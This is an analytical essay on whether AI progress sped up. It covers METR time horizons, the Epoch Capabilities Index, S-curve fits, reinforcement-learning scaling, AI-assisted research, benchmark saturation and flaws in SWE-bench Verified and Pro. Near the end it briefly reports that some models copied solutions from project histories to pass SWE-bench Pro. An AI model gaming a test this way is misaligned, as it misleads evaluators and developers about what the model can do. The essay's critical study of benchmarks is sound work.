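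The WeirdML comparison is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's explanations (tight limits on the models and too little early data) fit equally well. Ho and colleagues ran two relevant checks, but neither settles the matter. First, they refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks and got a yearly pace between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of them. But random selections keep the same mixture of benchmarks on average, so they can't reveal whether that mixture is tilted. Second, to see whether developers were tuning their models to the tests, they compared benchmarks on which developers report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could be chance. The faster trend after April 2024 had added about 0.45 units by the release of GPT-5, so tuning on that scale would explain at most about a quarter of the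 addition. But all the benchmarks in the comparison dated from 2024 or later, so it didn't test the effect of switching from old tests to new ones.

### A flat stretch in METR's data

The time horizon has a further assumption built into it, that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's formula with

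log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, α is the model's ability, t is the human time and β is a slope common to all models. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian made it a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, which could become steeper or flatter but never fall. A fuller version also let each task be harder or easier than its length implied.

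They then hid one-fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the hidden results. Both versions did better than the straight line on all twelve combinations of scoring rule and weighting. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from the pooled results.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

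Suppose ability rises steadily, but difficulty rises only a quarter as fast per doubling of task length inside the flat stretch as outside it. If the horizon doubles every seven months outside the stretch, it doubles in under two months inside it. Frontier models' horizon would then go from 3 to 30 minutes, or 3.3 doublings, in about six months, and take another 23 months to reach 5 hours. On a chart, this steady progress would look like a burst followed by a slowdown.

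Frontier models crossed this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. Any false burst of progress would therefore fall mostly in 2023 and 2024, and progress would look slower after models left the flat stretch. The flat stretch can't explain a doubling time that kept falling after horizons reached several hours.

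METR's published trend may also contain very little of this burst. Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons differ from METR's mainly for six models that METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes, some of which move outside METR's 95% intervals. The horizons of the strongest models hardly change. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates instead, rescaled to match METR's chart, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. By assuming a straight line, METR seems to have charted something closer to ability than to the length of task that models can complete. This is reassuring for anyone looking for acceleration, because it means that the uneven relation between human time and difficulty is not what bends the line. It doesn't rule out the seam that Lewis describes in the task set, because the ability estimates come from the same tasks and give short and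 long ones the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth itself, and their method doesn't use release dates.

### Which replies hold up

Stretching a scale smoothly would produce a smooth curve, whereas the data bend at a particular date. This objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out much. Between December 2021 and December 2025, a scale that stretched by about 36% for each year of steady progress would make the average slope after April 2024 about 1.85 times the average slope before it, the same ratio that Epoch AI found. In a later study, Epoch AI couldn't firmly distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Lewis's own explanation involves a changeover from one kind of test to another, which can produce a sharp bend at any date.

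The calculation does show that the distortion would have to be large enough to make a given gain in ability worth about three and a half times as many points at the end of those four years as at the start. Nobody has shown that the ECI is distorted that much, and Lewis concedes that people can judge some intervals well enough to reject absurd scales. But a factor of three or four isn't absurd, so the burden of proof shifts but the question remains open.

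The reply from practical units works better. A company that wants to know when AI will handle a month-long project doesn't need a scale of capability. Hours of skilled work are a real quantity, and if the doubling time has fallen, AI will be able to do month-long tasks sooner, whatever "capability" means. Lewis objects that the horizon doesn't measure usefulness either. As it rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% gain. That is a good reason not to infer productivity from the horizon, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that the length of METR's tasks that models can complete began to double faster. This claim covers only tasks like METR's, and if new tasks happen to fall on another flat stretch, the doubling time will change again for no deeper reason.

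In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked what evidence would count against the argument. The proposed tests include refitting the ECI with other curves, scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before it, and building the index from benchmarks with equal slopes before and after 2024. Another test is to rate every benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it needs and rebalance the mixture. If the apparent speed-up disappeared on matched benchmarks, the tilt in the benchmark mixture would be the likely cause. Lewis expects the speed-up to remain under other curves and to shrink only mildly on the older benchmarks, but says that such results wouldn't confirm that it is real.

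With that prediction, Lewis concedes that the most obvious corrections probably won't remove the speed-up. The disagreement with Epoch AI is then mostly about what the remaining speed-up means. The claim that *no* scale could show a speed-up is hard to test, because any result can be attributed to the scale. The claim about 2024 is easier to test but more limited. It depends on a single change of benchmarks, so it can't explain a further bend since late 2025 unless the benchmarks changed again. Models that trail the frontier offer another check. If the bend is built into the scale, their progress should speed up when they reach the ability that the frontier had in April 2024, whenever that is.

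## The view that the speed-up was a single step

On this view, AI developers found one large source of gains around 2024, and scores rose faster while developers exploited it. The scores are correct, but it is a mistake to treat this one speed-up as the start of a continuing acceleration.

People who hold this view disagree about what happens next. Some describe a jump, after which models went on improving at the old pace. Some expect faster progress until the source of gains runs out, and others think the pace rose once and will stay at the new level. These views lead to very different forecasts. If the pace rose from 6 points a year to 14 on the ECI and returned to 6 after two years, models would stay 16 points above the old trend. If the pace stayed at 14, the gap above the old trend would grow by 8 points every year.

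### Reinforcement learning catches up

The usual explanation for a single-step speed-up is that developers began using a larger share of their training compute, the computing power used to train models, for reinforcement learning. This stage follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and at first it took only a small share of the compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold fairly easily, but once the share reaches half, the amount can't grow much faster than the company's total compute.

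Suppose pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows fortyfold a year, so it catches up after two years. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 5. Pretraining then contributes about 6 points a year throughout. Reinforcement learning adds another 8 points a year while it is catching up, for a total of 14. After that, reinforcement learning compute can also grow only fourfold a year, so its contribution drops to 3 points a year and the total falls to 9.

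The assumptions are invented, though they reproduce the slopes of 6 and 14 points that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning and reasoning models. The argument also has a gap, because under these assumptions progress slows when the catch-up ends but returns fully to the old pace only if further reinforcement learning adds little or starts to take compute away from pretraining.

There is good evidence that the gains were large. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss are about equally good at the end of pretraining. According to a summary of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's AECI and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had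 a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137. The 15.5-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 therefore came mostly from what OpenAI did after pretraining. At the old pace of 6 points a year, a gain of that size would have taken about two and a half years.

### When the slowdown was due

In early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic suggested that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two years. Epoch AI concluded that year in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that growth could soon slow. By August, commenters on METR's chart were arguing that reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with pretraining at some companies. They expected the catch-up to leave progress less than a year ahead of where the long-run trend would have put it.

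Progress in 2025 was also less dramatic than some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had considered it plausible that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring 8-hour time horizons by August. Developers did expand reinforcement learning a great deal, but no very large jump followed. Time horizons doubled around every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically. The small size of this speed-up is a problem for the simplest form of the catch-up argument, because it leaves less for a catch-up to explain and less to lose once the catch-up ends.

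Early in 2026, after METR had revised its estimates, *METR Time Horizons* gave a best guess that progress would start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still have multiplied time horizons by about 116, instead of about 11 at the old pace. That gain, equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace, would remain after the slowdown.

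For a few months, the data were consistent with a single step. In spring 2026, Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the recent trend at 50% reliability, but on or below it at 80%. By November, however, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The slowdown had not arrived in 2026, but the later end of the developers' own range, early 2027, hasn't passed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that the share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. If that is right and the pace still holds through 2027, the gains must be coming from something other than increases in that share.

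### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, doubted even the steady exponential. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d the release date, σ the logistic function and γ a ceiling, while the two δs set the steepness and position of the curve. Growth on this curve is almost exponential at first. It passes a turning point at half the ceiling and then flattens. Kwa and colleagues had tried an S-curve too and put its turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

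The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average (root mean squared error), against 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most influence. A curve with their turning point and error puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute, although METR measured about four minutes. That miss is small in minutes but large on a logarithmic scale. Both fits also use all the available data, so neither had yet been tested on new data.

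A second model comes closer to the catch-up argument:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning training helps a strong base model more than a weak one. When both follow S-curves, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this reading, improvement in base models was slowing just as reasoning took over, and progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

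Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about such products. If several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together, the result grows exponentially until the first turning point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all afterwards. With two components, the slope on a logarithmic chart falls from two units to one to zero. The theorem explains how progress from a series of separate technologies could look like one exponential and then stop. It doesn't explain the speed-up in 2024, because the slope never rises. The fitted model can produce a speed-up only because it switches reasoning off for the earlier AI models and on for the later ones.

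The table compares the single S-curve with a steady seven-month doubling that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025.

| Date | Seven-month doubling | Single S-curve | Measured by METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 2.7 hours | 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 12.0 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 7.8 hours | 3.3 hours | up to 27 hours (public models, newer tasks) |

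The S-curve figures are approximate and rely on the curve's symmetry, which means that horizons at equal times before and after the turning point add up to the ceiling. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out 166 days after the turning point and had a horizon of about 162 minutes. Models from 166 days before the turning point had horizons of about 40 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, already had a horizon well above that before the paper appeared in February 2026.

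The model with two components did better, but only briefly. It stays near METR's original trend until July 2026, when that trend reaches about five hours. Reasoning is then about halfway to its limit, so under this model the horizon should level off at roughly ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed ten hours in February. METR's margins of error are wide at this length, and its task set has changed, but neither could plausibly explain the gap between a three-hour ceiling and 27 hours.

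Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. The later data support their point about fragility, since the steady seven-month trend was also too low by a factor of more than three. But the data don't support a plateau in 2025 or 2026.

### OpenAI's bend and Anthropic's bend

A lasting rise in pace is harder to rule out, and it matters whose models are on the frontier. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI frontier by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI then overtook its rivals and led for a while, so its trend and the industry's were almost the same. The early reasoning models on Epoch AI's list of record-setters fit this, since o1-mini, o1, o3 and o3-pro are all from OpenAI, with one Google DeepMind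 model between them.

Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024. Theirs came in late 2025 and, as far as the sparse data show, looked much like OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling between two roughly straight stretches. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speed-up, it was also faster after both, and it caught up. Each company had therefore sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same expansion of reinforcement learning, about a year later.

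In this example of how two such steps can combine, Company A and Company B both start at 100 points. Company A gains 6 points a year until the end of year 2 and 12 a year after that. Company B gains 7 points a year until the end of year 3 and 14 a year after that.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 106 | 107 | 107 | 7 |
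| 2 | 112 | 114 | 114 | 7 |
| 3 | 124 | 121 | 124 | 10 |
| 4 | 136 | 135 | 136 | 12 |
| 5 | 148 | 149 | 149 | 13 |
| 6 | 160 | 163 | 163 | 14 |

Neither company has sped up since year 3, and the frontier's yearly gain will stay at 14 points. A forecaster who sees that the gain has risen four years in a row might still predict 15 and then 16. Multiplying the two companies' speed-ups would be a worse mistake. The frontier's pace has only doubled, from 7 points a year to 14, but because each company doubled its own pace, a forecaster might infer a fourfold rise to 28.

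Anthropic's pace before its bend is the weak point in nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same pretraining loss, but oaoage lists their AECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. So Anthropic was already getting sizeable gains from reinforcement learning well before its bend, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model. Ten points in eight months is a rate of 15 a year, about the same as the industry's pace after the 2024 bend. Three models are few for estimating a slope, and AECI points aren't exactly ECI points, although the two scales agree closely for models of that period. Still, if reinforcement learning caused the late-2025 bend, it did so through a second, larger expansion at a company that was already benefiting from it.

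A jump alone fits Anthropic's record less well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models could show a single step up at Mythos, an especially large Anthropic model, with no other change of pace, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. When dprkay redrew the trend lines, a jump at Mythos fit the data quite well only when combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

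### The reply that AI is speeding up research

The rival explanation for Anthropic's bend is that its researchers now get so much help from AI that they find improvements faster. METR investigated this inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though METR also thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. This estimate is compatible with much of nostalgebraist's account, because reinforcement learning may have started the bend and AI help may have kept the pace up when it would otherwise have fallen.

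Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. METR quoted one Anthropic researcher who favoured a different cause, which dprkay reproduces only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

AI help would have to be very large to double the pace. Cotra estimates how large by working backwards from the doubling. Better models come from better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises the requirement today to perhaps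 ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

More direct evidence supports a lower figure. Kwa (2026), at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. "More than double" could mean ten times or only three, and three wouldn't be enough on Cotra's reasoning.

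OpenAI is a useful comparison because it went through its reinforcement learning step in 2024 and now has tools similar to Anthropic's. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, expects a similar effect at OpenAI if AI help doubled Anthropic's pace. OpenAI's own data show its researchers' use of coding tools and AI output up about 900% since July 2026, and a steep rise in code per person, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Researchers may be writing far more code without testing many more ideas. A second bend in OpenAI's trend would be strong evidence for AI help, because the company's first use of large-scale reinforcement learning is already past and couldn't explain it. A flat trend would count against AI help, unless OpenAI is short of compute for experiments and Anthropic isn't.

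Settling the question from the pace alone will take longer. In December 2026, Lifland pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had an unreleased model at 186.3 on the AECI, compared with 179.4 for the best public one. A commenter there put the company's pace at about two points a month, in line with its recent trend. That is evidence against a slowdown so far, but a steady pace fits both a single lasting rise and AI help. According to Cotra, AI help has to keep growing just to maintain the pace, because improvements get harder to find. Only a clear fall or a further rise in the pace would favour one explanation over the other.

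The most informative data would show how much compute Anthropic used and how much its models improved as a result. If the speed-up came from reinforcement learning catching up, the compute used for it should have risen unusually fast in late 2025, with each tenfold increase giving about the same gain as before. If AI help was the cause, the gain from a given amount of compute should have grown faster than it used to. METR's finding that total training compute did not start growing faster doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the total.

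Outsiders can attempt the calculation, but they lack basic facts. When Epoch AI tried to convert the benefit of reasoning training into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute, it didn't know whether OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Such figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, going back to early 2025, would show whether the bends followed changes in compute allocation or the automation of research.

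## Benchmarks that fill up and are replaced

All three views of the recent trend depend on lines that run through several generations of benchmarks, because few benchmarks stay useful long enough to record both the old pace and the new one. Connecting the generations requires statistical methods. People who skip that step often compare only how long each benchmark lasted, which makes AI progress seem to have been accelerating for decades.

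### The Dynabench chart

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a platform where people write test questions meant to fool current AI models. It plots results on popular benchmarks over time, with each benchmark rescaled so that the first result is −1 and human performance is 0. If the first model scored 60% and people score 90%, for example, a score of 75% becomes −0.5. Models took decades to pass people on the older benchmarks and only a few years on the newer ones. *Dynatask* (2022), a related paper, reports that saturation took several years for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, which test the recognition of handwritten digits, telephone speech and photographs. Saturation took about a year for the language tests SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

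In 2023, Kiela and three co-authors revisited the chart in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post for the company Contextual AI. They noted that scientists and publications had used it as a quick way to show that progress was accelerating. They called it "hopelessly outdated" and drew a new one with harder language benchmarks. The new curves were slightly less steep, partly because researchers had begun to test models with few or no examples of the task instead of first training them on the benchmark's own examples. The newer benchmarks still went from being introduced to being nearly solved much faster than the oldest ones. The chart also appears in Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), with data from 1998 to 2023.

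The time that models take to reach human level is a poor measure of their pace, because it also depends on how easy the benchmark is. Kiela and colleagues made this point themselves. They warned that unwanted biases in the data made many benchmarks artificially easy. Leading models scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't get past 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, a test of the same skill. (Annotators had written those questions to fool models of that kind, so a low score was partly built in.)

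A list of solved benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is because it leaves out recent benchmarks that will take longer to solve. On a list drawn up in 2022, a benchmark from 1998 could have taken up to 24 years to solve, but one from 2019 can appear only if models solved it within three. If half of all benchmarks from every period took two years to solve and half took ten, the solved benchmarks from 2005 would have taken six years on average by 2022 and those from 2018 exactly two, even though models were not solving benchmarks any faster.

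### One pace, three benchmarks

Even if models eventually solve every benchmark, a series of steeper and steeper benchmarks can create the same illusion. In the item response formula, a score of 10% means that a model's ability is about 2.2/a units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 90% means that it is the same distance above. If ability rises by v units a year, the number of years needed to climb from 10% to 90% is

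T = 2 ln 9 / (a·v) ≈ 4.4 / (a·v)

In the table, v is always 1. Whenever the best model reaches 90%, designers release a harder benchmark on which it scores 10%. Each new benchmark is also 1.5 times as steep as the last.

| Benchmark | Discrimination a | Ability at 10% | Ability at 90% | Years to climb | Average gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 18 points |
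| Second | 1.5 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 27 points |
| Third | 2.25 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 41 points |

Anyone who timed the climbs would conclude that progress had become 2.25 times as fast. But multiplying each time by a gives 4.4 in every row, so the pace never changed. The best models' scores aren't enough to determine a, so a line that rises faster could mean a steeper benchmark or faster progress.

Real benchmarks may have changed in this way. Lewis estimates in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which matches the step from the first row to the second. That change alone would shorten the average climb by a third. A higher starting score also shortens the climb. With a at 1, reaching 90% takes 4.4 years from 10% but 3.0 years from 30%.

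Changes in benchmark design can also hide a real speed-up. If designers mix easier and harder tasks, so that a falls from 1 to 0.5 just as the pace of progress doubles, the climb still takes 4.4 years.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

The Evaluating Evaluations Coalition, a group of researchers who study how people test AI, has counted how many benchmarks are full (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*). The researchers collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and added others from widely cited papers. They removed multimodal benchmarks and those without usable leaderboards, filled some gaps, and ended up with 60.

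They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but could still score much higher, they call the benchmark stagnated. Human performance plays no part in the definition, since a benchmark can still separate models that all beat people. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

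where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the study estimates noise. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 400-question test with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 87%, this gives an S of 0.92, or very high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.17, which is low. When they switched to the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order but only 18% kept the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.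 The formula also has no separate term for how close scores are to the maximum, so it can give a high value to a benchmark on which all the top models are stuck at 30%.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula depends on the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests. In the raw data, the link with age was weak and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only eight benchmarks did so. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

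If all benchmarks filled up at the same rate, the oldest should be far more saturated than the newest. The small difference between them could mean that newer benchmarks fill up faster. It could also mean that the older benchmarks still in use are unusually slow to fill up, because developers tend to stop reporting results on benchmarks that no longer show differences between their models. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it records which benchmarks were saturated at a single point in time, not when each became saturated.

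### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Ho and colleagues use models tested on several benchmarks to place all the benchmarks on one scale, which avoids comparing lifespans. In this simplified example, two models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 18% | 1 |
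| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | not tested | 82% | 3 |

Setting the old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1 fixes the scale. The scores on that benchmark then put P, Q and R at abilities of 0, 1 and 2. R scores 50% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2. The log odds of success on it rise from −1.5 for Q to 0 for R, a difference of one unit of ability, so its discrimination is 1.5. S has log odds of +1.5 on the new benchmark, which puts its ability at 3, one unit above R. P and S can now be compared even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. This method needs at least two shared models, here Q and R, because the new benchmark has two unknowns, its difficulty and its discrimination.

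The real calculation estimates everything at once. Ho and colleagues fix the scale with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and leave out models with three or fewer benchmark results because these do little to link the benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not force abilities to rise steadily over time.

Errors in the links can still distort the trend. If R had scored 91% on the old benchmark instead of 88%, its ability would be 2.3. The new benchmark would then seem less steep, with a discrimination of 1.14, and S would move up to 3.6. The step from R to S would grow from 1 unit to 1.3, so an error of three percentage points would look like faster progress. Scores near the ceiling are especially risky. In the simple model behind *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points,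 compared with about 4 points for a score of 95%.

Such errors tend to average out when there are many shared models. The newest benchmarks are linked least reliably because few models have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The first models to succeed on them could then be rated too highly, making the most recent part of the trend too steep until more results came in. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even if its own results don't.

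*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of how AI prices change once quality is taken into account, joins its benchmarks on a scale fixed by GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It links the generations of benchmarks in two stages, carrying fixed values over from one to the next. It also excludes benchmarks that no longer separate recent models. This removes the least reliable links, but mistakes in the values carried over would remain.

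### Looking for a speed-up on the joined scale

Ho and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the answer. They generated models whose ability rose steadily until a chosen date and then at least twice as fast, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. One example had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between bounds such as 5% and 95%. They then checked whether the method could recover the models' abilities from these scores and identify when progress sped up.

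With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. In data with no speed-up, the false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

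The simulation is an easier test of the method than real data. Its invented scores follow the S-curve that the method assumes, and Lewis disputes that assumption. Its invented benchmarks also get harder on a fixed schedule, while real designers react to the latest models. The simulation therefore shows that joining can handle benchmarks that fill up, but it doesn't test whether joining can handle benchmarks whose content changes along with the models.

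On the real scores, the slope ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues chose, so by their rule they didn't detect an acceleration. The false-alarm rate matters more than the small gap between 1.95 and 2. If the simulations used the same threshold, ratios of 1.95 or more would occur by chance at least 38% of the time on average.

The main analysis uses results from 2023 onward. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from earlier years, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the bend moved to mid-2024. They also used the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 to forecast the following year, deliberately choosing an unfavourable date just before the first reasoning models came out. The forecast was only slightly too low, but it missed by more when they included the earlier data.

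Ho and colleagues refitted their model on 100 random selections of benchmarks, but they recalculated only the slope for the whole period, so the refits don't test the speed-up. In 95% of the refits, that slope was between about 20% below and 19% above the median. If the early slope were 19% too low and the late slope 20% too high, the corrected ratio of late to early slope would be about 1.3. Slopes over shorter periods probably vary more, so 1.3 isn't a firm lower limit. Repeating the bend test on each of the 100 selections would check the speed-up better.

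### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Joining benchmarks assumes that a higher score means more ability. If models have seen the answers, or the answer key is wrong, the scores are misleading. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem describes a fault in an open-source Python project. The model changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model can't see.

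*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark. To check whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. Researchers call such exposure contamination, and it is hard to avoid when both the problems and their solutions are public.

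OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, but it now labels the benchmark as flawed.

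The two faults affect scores in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included details from the project's later release notes. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination on that scale could matter a great deal.

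Faulty tests can also hide progress by making a benchmark seem to level off while models are still improving. If no model could pass the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in the logarithm of the odds if the ceiling is 100%, but about 1.25, or three and a half times as much, if the ceiling is 84%. The real ceiling is less definite because GPT-5.2 passed some of the faulty problems.

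OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, and the switch shows how replacing a benchmark can look like acceleration. The best score on Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month, compared with 1 point a month at the end of Verified's useful life. Progress therefore appeared to become seven times as fast. Converting the scores to log-odds reduces the difference to a factor of 5.6, and allowing for the 84% ceiling on Verified reduces it to about 1.6. The remaining difference could come from Pro's own steepness and faults or from faster progress, and the scores on these two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which.

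Pro turned out to have similar flaws. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after estimating that about 30% of the problems were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, found 15–24% of Pro's problems unsolvable. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound problem would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of Pro's tests accept incomplete solutions, which would explain part of the excess. Copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

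Scores can rise even when neither the models nor the questions change. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified, including the software models work through and the limit on how much text they can produce, and the models did significantly better. Epoch AI retested key models, and its chart now shows only results from the new setup by default. If it had added new models' results to the old ones, the upgrade would have looked like a sudden jump in ability.

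### How much of the 2024 speed-up is left

Contamination would have to be very large and widespread to explain the whole speed-up on the joined scale. By the release of GPT-5, the faster pace had added 0.45 units, or nearly 11 ECI points. False gains of that size would lift a score from 50% to about 70% on a benchmark where scores rise slowly with capability, such as WeirdML, and to about 90% on one where they rise steeply, such as ARC-AGI. Most benchmarks in the index would need to be inflated this much, and the inflation would have to have grown mainly after April 2024 to make progress appear to speed up then.

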